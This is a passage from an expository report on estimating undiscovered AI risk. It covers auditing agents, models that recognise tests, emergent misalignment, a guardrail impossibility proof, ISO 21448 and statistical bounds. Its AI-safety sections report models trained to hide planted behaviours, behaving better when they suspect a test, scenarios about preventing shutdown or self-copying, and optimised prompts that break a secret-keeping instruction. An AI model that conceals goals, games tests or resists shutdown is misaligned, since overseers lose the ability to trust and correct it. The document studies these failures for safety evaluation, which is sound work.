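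Some apparent false alarms are real discoveries. Egler and colleagues' auditor gave high scores to some harmless models because ordinary fine-tuning had slightly weakened their safeguards. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in an AI agent's records and found that one of them had created a second violation. The first answer key omitted this second violation and so penalised any auditor that reported it. Such scoring discourages the search for unforeseen risks, so a person should check unexpected findings before dismissing them.

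Concealment makes audits much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. The scoring was lenient, because the agent had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be correct. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

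Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of earlier tests described this, but the agent attributed it to flattery. Agents also tend to fixate on their first idea. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

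### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a circuit breaker, a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test fell by a median of 47.3%. The researchers could count only cases where a model stated its suspicion.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism differently, by showing a judge model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was the audit. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. Petri's coding audits fooled it 4.6% of the time, or 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code. The tested model did not cheat significantly more often in the more realistic audits, so recognising the test may have made little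 difference to how often it cheated.

Audits were much harder to make realistic when the stakes were high. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, audits fooled the judge only 19.3% of the time, even after the researchers rewrote the scenario and added real resources. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes newer methods that together tripled this kind of score. The difficulty is still a problem for security-critical settings, where the most important cases are rare emergencies that look contrived.

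A model can also pass a test because the test did not work as intended. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that several models scored zero for misbehaviour in a scenario about copying themselves out of their developer's control because they had not noticed the planned shutdown meant to prompt it. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that some auditor models refuse to play a malicious user, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. Before counting a pass, evaluators should check that the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave and that the auditor played its assigned role.

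### Emergent misalignment, a risk found by accident

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, with nothing in the data to indicate that the code was insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model gave its code a fair security rating of 15 out of 100, but also rated its own alignment, meaning how well its goals match human values, at only 40.

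The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other subjects. It sometimes answered that AIs should rule the world, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a wider set of 48. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Training on a narrow task had produced bad behaviour far outside it, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

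Betley's *Finding emergent misalignment* describes a discovery that looks very lucky. The code experiment had failed once and had low priority, and the team could have published its paper without trying again. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. The experiment was not about alignment, and Betley could not say why he had asked the model about its own alignment. The final wording of one question that revealed the problem draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong.

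A benchmark of coding skill would have shown only that the model wrote insecure code. Betley noticed an unexpected answer and followed it up, which red teams can do if they have time. But if a finding this large depended on so many coincidences, other researchers have probably come close to similar findings and missed them.

Later work showed that insecure code was not the only cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding a model for wrong answers. They traced it to a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned models. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed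 the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Blocking a persona-related part of the model's internal activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. The block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a practical remedy.

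In Betley's experiments, most of the misalignment disappeared when the same code was explained as being for a security course. Nadaf did not see this difference in the smaller model's answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misalignment was sensitive to minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. This is a reason for caution about quick repairs in general, though the paper did not repeat OpenAI's experiment.

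Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some attribute it to a persona, others to the intent implied by the training data, and others to the training process. Domingues and colleagues also built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in quite different ways. Emergent misalignment is now a known failure that a fixed test can check for.

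This effect gives the grid company a reason to test more widely after fine-tuning. If the vendor uses carelessly labelled examples to retrain the part of the system that reads crew notes, the company should also test that part on tasks unrelated to notes.

### A proof about guardrails

Testers never know whether they have found every failure. For systems built on language models, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) concludes that there is always another one. Guardrails are rules and filters meant to block forbidden user inputs, or prompts. The paper, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, offers a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

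The proof has three main premises. Prompts are text strings of any length. A policy forbids infinitely many of them, because every forbidden prompt has longer variants that are also forbidden. The guardrails act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

The central step comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. It works as follows:

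1. Choose a large number *n*, and for each forbidden prompt *x* consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
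4. This program is short. It has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If *n* is a million and the rest takes 50,000 bits (an illustrative figure), the program has about 50,020 bits.
5. If the program ever found a proof, it would output *x* despite being far shorter than *n* bits. The statement about *x* would then be false, although the checker had accepted a proof of it. A sound checker therefore never accepts such a proof, and some true statements remain beyond it.

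Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. A second version of the proof covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but the limits are so high that nobody could test every possible prompt.

### How far the proof reaches

The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail can decide whether the prompt breaks the policy without knowing anything about that program. The search in step 3 also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes a way to tell them from the permitted ones, and that would already be a perfect filter. The argument seems to need another premise to get from the unprovable statement to a successful attack, and the paper does not provide one.

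A system that refuses every prompt has a single rule as its only guardrail. Chaitin's argument still applies to its checker, which cannot prove certain facts about program lengths, yet no prompt gets through. The conclusion that some prompt gets through therefore cannot hold for every set of guardrails. At most, it holds for systems that answer a wide range of prompts, which are the useful ones.

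Engineers can test every input to a system that accepts only a small fixed set. Suppose an electricity grid company replaces the free-text notes its crews send to dispatchers with a form that has five fields and ten options in each. There are then 10⁵ = 100,000 possible notes, and engineers can test them all and have the software reject anything else. They still could not test every note together with every state of the grid, so the form would close only one route of attack. Dispatchers would also lose any information that a crew can give only in its own words.

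The practical warning is better supported than the proof. Human language is ambiguous, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. If a system accepts free text, the company should assume that some harmful prompt will work.

Even if the proof succeeded completely, it would show only that a failing prompt exists. Vassilev stresses that it gives attackers no method for finding one, and it also leaves open how much effort the search would take. Testing is needed to estimate that effort, because an attacker who needs an hour is a very different threat from one who needs ten years.

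Vassilev therefore advises making new attacks more expensive to find than attackers can afford. In a June 2026 release, NIST sets out the three parts of this advice: red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating the guardrails against what the teams find, and operators should limit the damage of a successful attack and recover quickly. The grid company depends on the vendor for the second part, which also requires learning of failures that appear in use.

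The cost of finding a working prompt deters some attackers more than others. If it costs $2 million (an illustrative figure), an extortion gang that hopes for $500,000 will probably go elsewhere, but a foreign military preparing a blackout may consider it cheap. An operator of critical infrastructure therefore has more reason than most to invest in limiting the damage. For example, a conventional interlock would still protect a repair crew, whatever prompt the attacker found.

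## Estimating the risk that has not been found

After months of analysis and testing, the grid company has a list of hazards and a log of failures. It still has to decide whether the risk that appears in neither is small enough to accept. Car makers face the same decision with driver-assistance systems, and their industry has a standard for making it.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), covers harm that a vehicle can cause without any fault in its electronics, because the specification has a gap or the system does not perform well enough. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. The night-shift bias in the grid company's alarm ranking is a problem of this kind, since the software works as the vendor built it.

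The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the grid, the four areas might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a repair runs past its scheduled end | Area 1: one line fails in calm weather |
| Unknown | Area 3: a substation's clock drifts | Area 4: an odd burst of alarms that the system happens to rank correctly |

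The company's engineers could not fill in the bottom row themselves, because writing a scenario down makes it known. Area 4 is probably large for a learned system. Madala and Do point out in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that a model can respond correctly to situations its engineers never considered.

Analysis and testing move a hazardous scenario from Area 3 (unknown) to Area 2 (known) by revealing it. Engineers can then move it to Area 1 (known and not hazardous) by changing the design, restricting where the system may operate or handing control back to a person. Scenarios that look strange in a test but prove harmless move from Area 4 (unknown and not hazardous) to Area 1. The aim is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. However, a vendor update can make a familiar situation hazardous, which puts it in Area 3 until someone notices.

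### The release decision

Nobody can remove all the scenarios from Area 3 or count them. Madala and Do therefore see the standards as focusing on evidence that unknown scenarios are rare, and on collecting them as they appear.

The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, which marks the point where risk becomes unreasonable. The draft's example is one accident per so many kilometres, a figure from traffic statistics, though regulators sometimes set their own thresholds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual principles behind such criteria. A new system might have to be at least as safe as what it replaces, bring more safety than it takes away, keep its risk as low as is reasonably practicable, or add very little to people's ordinary risk of dying. Engineers then turn the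 criterion into validation targets, which are measurable goals for tests in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, each with a stated statistical confidence.

The developer evaluates the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. According to *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by the car-industry standards body ASAM, the case for a vehicle's safety depends on proof that it behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter other unsafe ones.

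Suppose, for illustration, that dispatchers working without AI wrongly restore power to a line under repair in one switching plan out of 10,000, and that the company wants the AI system to do at least as well. The company then needs to know how many trials without such a mistake would be enough to show this.

### The rule of three

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, when *n* is above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

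The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run of length *n* would happen less than 5% of the time.

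The grid company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 47,000 trials to show a rate below one in 10,000. If, for illustration, the control room handles 200 recommendations a day, three million trials would take 41 years.

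Testing soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the levels life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix their causes, still require excessive testing.

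How much a clean result shows also depends on how well the testers recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before giving weight to a report that found none. If the grid company's testers notice only half of the bad recommendations, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Good-Turing and the next new type of failure

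The rule of three is for a kind of failure that testers are looking for and have not seen. Once a red team has logged many failures, the company can also ask how likely the next one is to be of a new type. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate for this sort of question while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

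Suppose the log holds 200 failures, and 30 types appear in it only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 30/200 = 15%. To see why, suppose we remove each failure in turn and check whether the other 199 include one of the same type. For 170 failures, they do. Each of the remaining 30 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

With 200 failures the estimate is still rough. If another 25 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 6.5% to 23.5%. The company can also estimate how many new types another 200 failures would bring, as ecologists do for species. It takes the number of types seen once, subtracts those seen twice, adds those seen three times, and so on. If 20 types appear three times and 15 appear four times, which accounts for all 200 failures, the estimate is 30 − 25 + 20 − 15 = 10 new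 types. The method becomes unreliable for predictions beyond twice the log's current size.

This is useful for deciding whether to keep testing. If only two of the 200 failures were one-offs, the red team would learn little from more tests of the same kind and should try a different kind. But the 15% is a share of failures, not of recommendations. If the system fails in 1% of its recommendations, about 0.15% of recommendations would fail in a new way. The estimate also doesn't include severity, so the ten new types could all be trivial, or one of them could kill a repair worker.

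### Forecasting the worst case at scale

A language model may pass every test on a thousand inputs and still fail in use, because it will then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed forecasting such failures from near misses. A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, and this probability contains more information than a simple pass. The forecast has four steps:

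1. For each test input, measure the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the fraction of inputs that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs expected in deployment. This gives the forecast for the worst of them, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

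The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. According to this theory, the highest values in many kinds of random data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line is nearly straight.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test inputs produces the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, so that −ln *p* is 6.9, and the line has an illustrative slope of *a* = −3. Extending the line to a million deployment inputs divides −ln *p* by 1,000^(1/3) = 10, which gives 0.69 and a *p* of 50%. At least one input in deployment would then produce the behaviour in about half of attempts, even though the failure looked negligible in the test.

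Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% did. The average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

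The total risk can be high even when no single input is likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes, sampling many answers to every request takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases.

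The method did much worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case chosen to illustrate a large error.

Their analysis gives two ways this can happen. The line may curve beyond the range of the test, making the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of input may also be missing from the test, making the forecast too low. To study the second problem, they told a model to keep a password secret and attacked it mostly with ordinary tricks. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger because software had optimised them against the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment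 of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the results of the ordinary tricks can't predict how well the optimised prompts will work.

The two results are compatible. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment requests from the same generator, so those requests were probably fairly uniform, while real users send a mixture. A grid company that tested only summer thunderstorms should therefore not extrapolate from those tests to ice storms.

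Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they used a version that changes the model as little as possible. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

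Testers can sometimes avoid both extrapolation and millions of trials by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause failure. In importance sampling, they test such inputs more often than they occur in real use, then correct for this in the estimate. If icy conditions are 100 times as common in the test as on the real grid, each failure in ice counts as one hundredth of a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this method to estimate error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others.

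*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produces the worst behaviour, generates similar prompts and repeats. As an illustration, if it keeps the worst 10% three times and 40% of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model's output would be far too long.

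Both methods give a probability that depends on the chosen mix of inputs. Eshra and colleagues build their mix by mapping random numbers to words, and caution that their results do not estimate how often failures happen in real use. The grid company would have to supply a realistic mix of storms, repairs and sensor faults, and any mistake in that mix would carry over into the estimate.

### Independence, stability and sorting

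The statistical estimates assume that trials are independent. Suppose the vendor's 10,000 simulated storms without a failure are variations on 100 templates, and the template alone determines whether the system fails. The vendor then has 100 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%. Automated auditors have the same problem when they produce thousands of conversations from a few hundred seed instructions.

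Failures in operation can also be related. If two alarm systems each miss one urgent alarm in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same alarm about one time in a million. If they were trained on the same archive and share a tenth of their misses, both will miss the same alarm about one time in 10,000. Butler and Finelli treat independence as the key unproven assumption behind running separately written programs side by side.

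The estimates also assume that conditions in use match those in the test and stay the same. The vendor's simulator ended every repair on schedule, so no number of clean runs could bound the risk from repairs that overrun. An update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials should restart from zero. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use and labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

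In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to match test conditions to real use by replaying real conversations and letting the new model write the next answer. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the predictions with its behavior after release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The prediction was that it would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough.

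Overall, the replay was about as accurate as assuming that nothing had changed from the previous model. It was better mainly for behaviours whose frequency did change, giving the closer estimate in eight of eleven cases. This is good evidence that a company can forecast common failures before release, and the grid company could replay last year's alarms through each update. But OpenAI says its method can only estimate failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and a replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues also warn that people may use a more capable model in new ways, which a replay of old conversations would miss.

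Good-Turing depends on sorting failures correctly into types, but AI failures have no natural boundaries between types. If the red team files every failure under "ranked an urgent alarm too low", there are no one-offs and the estimate is 0%. If it treats each substation and hour as a separate type, nearly every failure is a one-off and the estimate approaches 100%. A sensible rule is to group two failures together if the same fix would prevent both, but engineers often do not know why a learned system failed until long after they have logged the failure. The company should at least have two people sort the log separately and report both estimates.

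### An attacker who chooses the inputs

A system's overall failure rate is a weighted average. If *P*(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails on it, the failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all inputs. Testing can show that this average is low, but a low average puts no useful limit on the highest *f*(*x*). An attacker ignores how often an input normally occurs and looks for one on which the system is likely to fail.

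Suppose exactly one of the form's 100,000 possible crew notes produces a dangerous recommendation. A test of 10,000 notes chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing it. If the test does miss it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. But an attacker who discovers the note can send it every time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 95%. Good-Turing fails for attacks because attackers have a motive to look for types of failure that are missing from the defenders' log. Extreme-value forecasting seems better suited because it concerns the worst input, but it forecasts the worst of *n* inputs from a given source. A deliberate search may find something much worse, as the optimised password prompts did. Jones and colleagues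 studied only adversaries who do not adapt to the model. Robustness tests, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 and 24029-3 cover for neural networks, do not rule out such attacks either, since an attacker can use inputs that the tests left out.

ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself, but it does not cover attacks. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which the 2021 draft assigns to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The draft's example of feature abuse is a driver who fits a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

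This division makes sense for statistics because it separates events with a stable frequency from those without one. But the grid company would make a serious mistake if it borrowed the four areas and treated the resulting number as its whole residual risk, because that number would not include the risk of a foreign military preparing a blackout.

Statistics can provide limited information about the effort an attack takes. If a red team spends 800 hours without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 267 hours, assuming the chance of success is the same every hour. This bound applies only to attackers with the same skills, tools and access as the red team, and one newly published technique can make it obsolete.

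### Whether to use the numbers

The best reason to calculate these estimates is that the company will decide whether to release the system with or without them. Without an estimate, a manager may take 300 trials with no failures as proof of safety, although a system that fails 1% of the time could produce the same result. Medicine has relied on such estimates for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for harms that did not appear in a drug's trials. Developers can also compare their forecasts with real use, as OpenAI did, and learn from their mistakes.

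Estimates of undiscovered risk, however, can rarely show that a system is as reliable as security-critical settings require. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that only fairly modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. A precise figure may also hide weak assumptions from the people who act on it. For example, I. J. Good's formula can give 15% even when the log was badly sorted.

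The estimates seem much more useful for refusing a release than for approving one, because a reassuring figure may mean only that the test left something out. If a fair test gives a bound on the risk that is above the acceptance criterion, or finds new types of failure every day, the company has a sound reason to wait.

Even so, a company that always acts on the upper bound can make the wrong choice. Suppose its manual procedure fails in 0.2% of cases, and a new system has passed all 1,000 of its trials. The upper bound on the new system's failure rate is 0.3%, so the company keeps the manual procedure. But a system that failed in 0.2% of cases would have only a 14% chance of passing them all, so the evidence favours the new system.

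Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn of this effect and recommend being "candid" rather than "conservative". In their Bayesian method, the analyst states in advance how likely each failure rate seems (the prior), updates this with the test results, and carries the whole range of uncertainty into the decision. Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance still requires judgement, because common choices give different results. After 1,000 clean trials, one gives an expected failure rate of 0.10% and another 0.05%. Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer priors that use real information, such as the vendor's record with other grid operators. For a new model with no such record, the prior is mostly opinion, and the company should calculate the result with several priors before relying on any one result.

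## Measuring sensitivity to inputs and assumptions

Calculating a result with several priors is a simple sensitivity assessment because it shows how much the result depends on one assumption. The word "sensitivity" has two other common meanings in this field. Machine-learning engineers use it for how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Security staff use it for how much damage a leak of information or a system failure would cause, which they grade with labels such as "Secret" or "safety-critical".

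Each kind of sensitivity helps in the search for unforeseen risks. Changing a model's inputs can expose a failure that nobody had described. Changing the assumptions behind a risk estimate can show that the estimate depends on a guess, or that two hazards are dangerous only together. A grade largely determines how hard people look for failures, though it doesn't reveal any by itself.

### Stability and sensitivity of a neural network

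ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. A good system needs both. In the 2022 draft of the standard, stability means not responding to noise, and sensitivity means responding to changes that carry information. (The published version reverses the note on sensitivity, apparently by mistake.) In the grid company's system, a 0.5% flicker in a voltage reading should not affect the alarm ranking, but a breaker closing may well have to change the recommendation.

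Testers therefore have to know beforehand which changes should not matter. ISO/IEC requires a stability criterion to state the input range, the output range and the expected property. It also advises against such criteria for chaotic systems, except to compare networks. Since a single switch can change the state of a whole line, the grid company should test stability with the switch positions held fixed.

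The 2023 standard covers formal methods, which use mathematics to check a property for every input in a range. Suppose the network gives an urgent alarm the score max(0, 4*x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are two readings that normally equal 1, and gives a rival alarm a score of 2. If each reading can be off by up to 0.1, the urgent alarm scores lowest when *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 1.1, which gives 2.5. This is still above 2, which proves that the urgent alarm ranks first for every combination of errors in that range. If each reading can be off by up to 0.3, then *x* = 0.7 and *y* = 1.3 give 1.5, a counterexample in which the rival ranks first. The company can also calculate how large the errors can be before the ranking might change. The urgent alarm stays first if the errors are below 0.2, where its lowest score is 4 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, the same as the rival's.

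The result can also be inconclusive. Real networks have many layers, so some methods keep the calculation manageable by overestimating the range of values each layer can produce. If the estimated ranges of two scores overlap, the true ranges may or may not overlap.

Most proofs of this kind are local: they hold only for inputs close to one sample. In ISO/IEC's example, the network must still recognise a car in an image after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, and the proof does not extend to other images. A global property holds for all valid inputs, but someone has to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible for voltages and currents, which have physical limits, and much harder for a crew's free-text notes.

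A system can pass these tests at every step and still lead dispatchers into a dangerous situation over several steps. ISO/IEC uses the term reachability for whether a system that keeps acting on its surroundings can arrive at a given set of states, such as a blackout. With 400 basic recommendations, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of five, so sampling would leave nearly all of them untested.

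### Statistical tests with thresholds set beforehand

When testers cannot obtain a proof, they can sample. A companion draft from December 2025, ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods. ISO still listed it as a draft in June 2026, after voting had closed, and no published edition seems to have appeared by December 2026.

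The most direct method in the draft is to run the same test under expected and unexpected conditions and measure the drop in performance. If the grid system puts the right alarm first in 96% of ordinary storms and 84% of ice storms (illustrative figures), the drop is 12 percentage points. ISO/IEC recommends this method especially for conditions outside the intended domain. In its example, testers try a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany on Austrian German, so that users know what to expect if they use it for Austrian German anyway. The size of the drop can mislead, because a system that scores 60% in ordinary storms and 58% in ice storms has a smaller drop than the grid system but performs much worse in both.

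Testers who understand a disturbance well enough to imitate it can also run a targeted test, in which they apply it to many inputs and count how often the output changes when it should not. For instance, they might swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors. The test does not require correct answers, because it compares the system's output only with its output on the unaltered input. This helps the grid company, whose archive contains the night shift's habits. Its testers can replay a storm from 14:00 with the clock set to 02:00 and everything else unchanged. If an urgent alarm then drops down the list, they have found the night-shift bias without relying on the archive's labels.

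A third method estimates the probability that a random disturbance will violate a stated property, such as an urgent alarm staying in the top three when every reading shifts by up to 2%. If the company allows a violation probability of one in 10,000, the rule of three requires about 30,000 random shifts without a violation. The result applies to only one storm. For rare violations, ISO/IEC refers to methods that work towards the failure in stages. They give no guarantee, but they can produce counterexamples. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) describes a simple variant that adds increasingly strong random noise and plots the network's error, with a confidence interval, against the noise level. The curve could show the company whether the ranking gets worse gradually or abruptly at a certain noise level.

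The draft measures resistance to attack separately, by searching for small changes that cause errors and counting how often they succeed.

For all three methods, testers have to set the threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if it stays below that threshold. This prevents a vendor from seeing a drop of 12 points and then deciding that 15 would have been acceptable. The threshold can still be lenient, because ISO/IEC gives no figures and lets the choice depend on the task, the context and good practice. If nobody sets a threshold at the start of a project, the developers may also choose one during development, based on a baseline evaluation. The grid company would do better to write its own limits into the contract.

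### Finding disturbances that nobody listed

Testers can only apply disturbances that someone has thought of, and ISO/IEC describes two approaches to identifying them. In the top-down approach, which it recommends at the start of a project, the team breaks the intended domain into parts and derives disturbances from each. For a self-driving car, these parts are weather, lighting and road conditions. In the bottom-up approach, the team starts from disturbances in real data. By collecting reports of failures in the field, it can identify categories of disturbance that nobody knew about.

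The grid company's top-down list might include ice, lightning, noisy sensors and late crew notes, but it would omit clock drift unless somebody thought of time stamps. Working bottom-up, the company might collect 20 bad rankings from a year of operation and notice that 14 came from substations whose clocks were wrong (illustrative figures). It could then add clock drift to the list and test for it. The bottom-up route is more likely to reveal a new kind of disturbance, but the failures have to happen first. In a security-critical setting, the company should look for them in simulations, near misses and other operators' records as well as in its own accidents.

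The draft assigns performance drops and targeted tests to the top-down route, and the estimated probability of violation to the bottom-up one. This division seems too neat, because the bottom-up estimate also depends on what testers choose to vary. Sampling can turn up a strange input that nobody would have listed, but only within the range they chose. For example, testers who never vary the clocks won't discover that clocks matter, however many samples they take.

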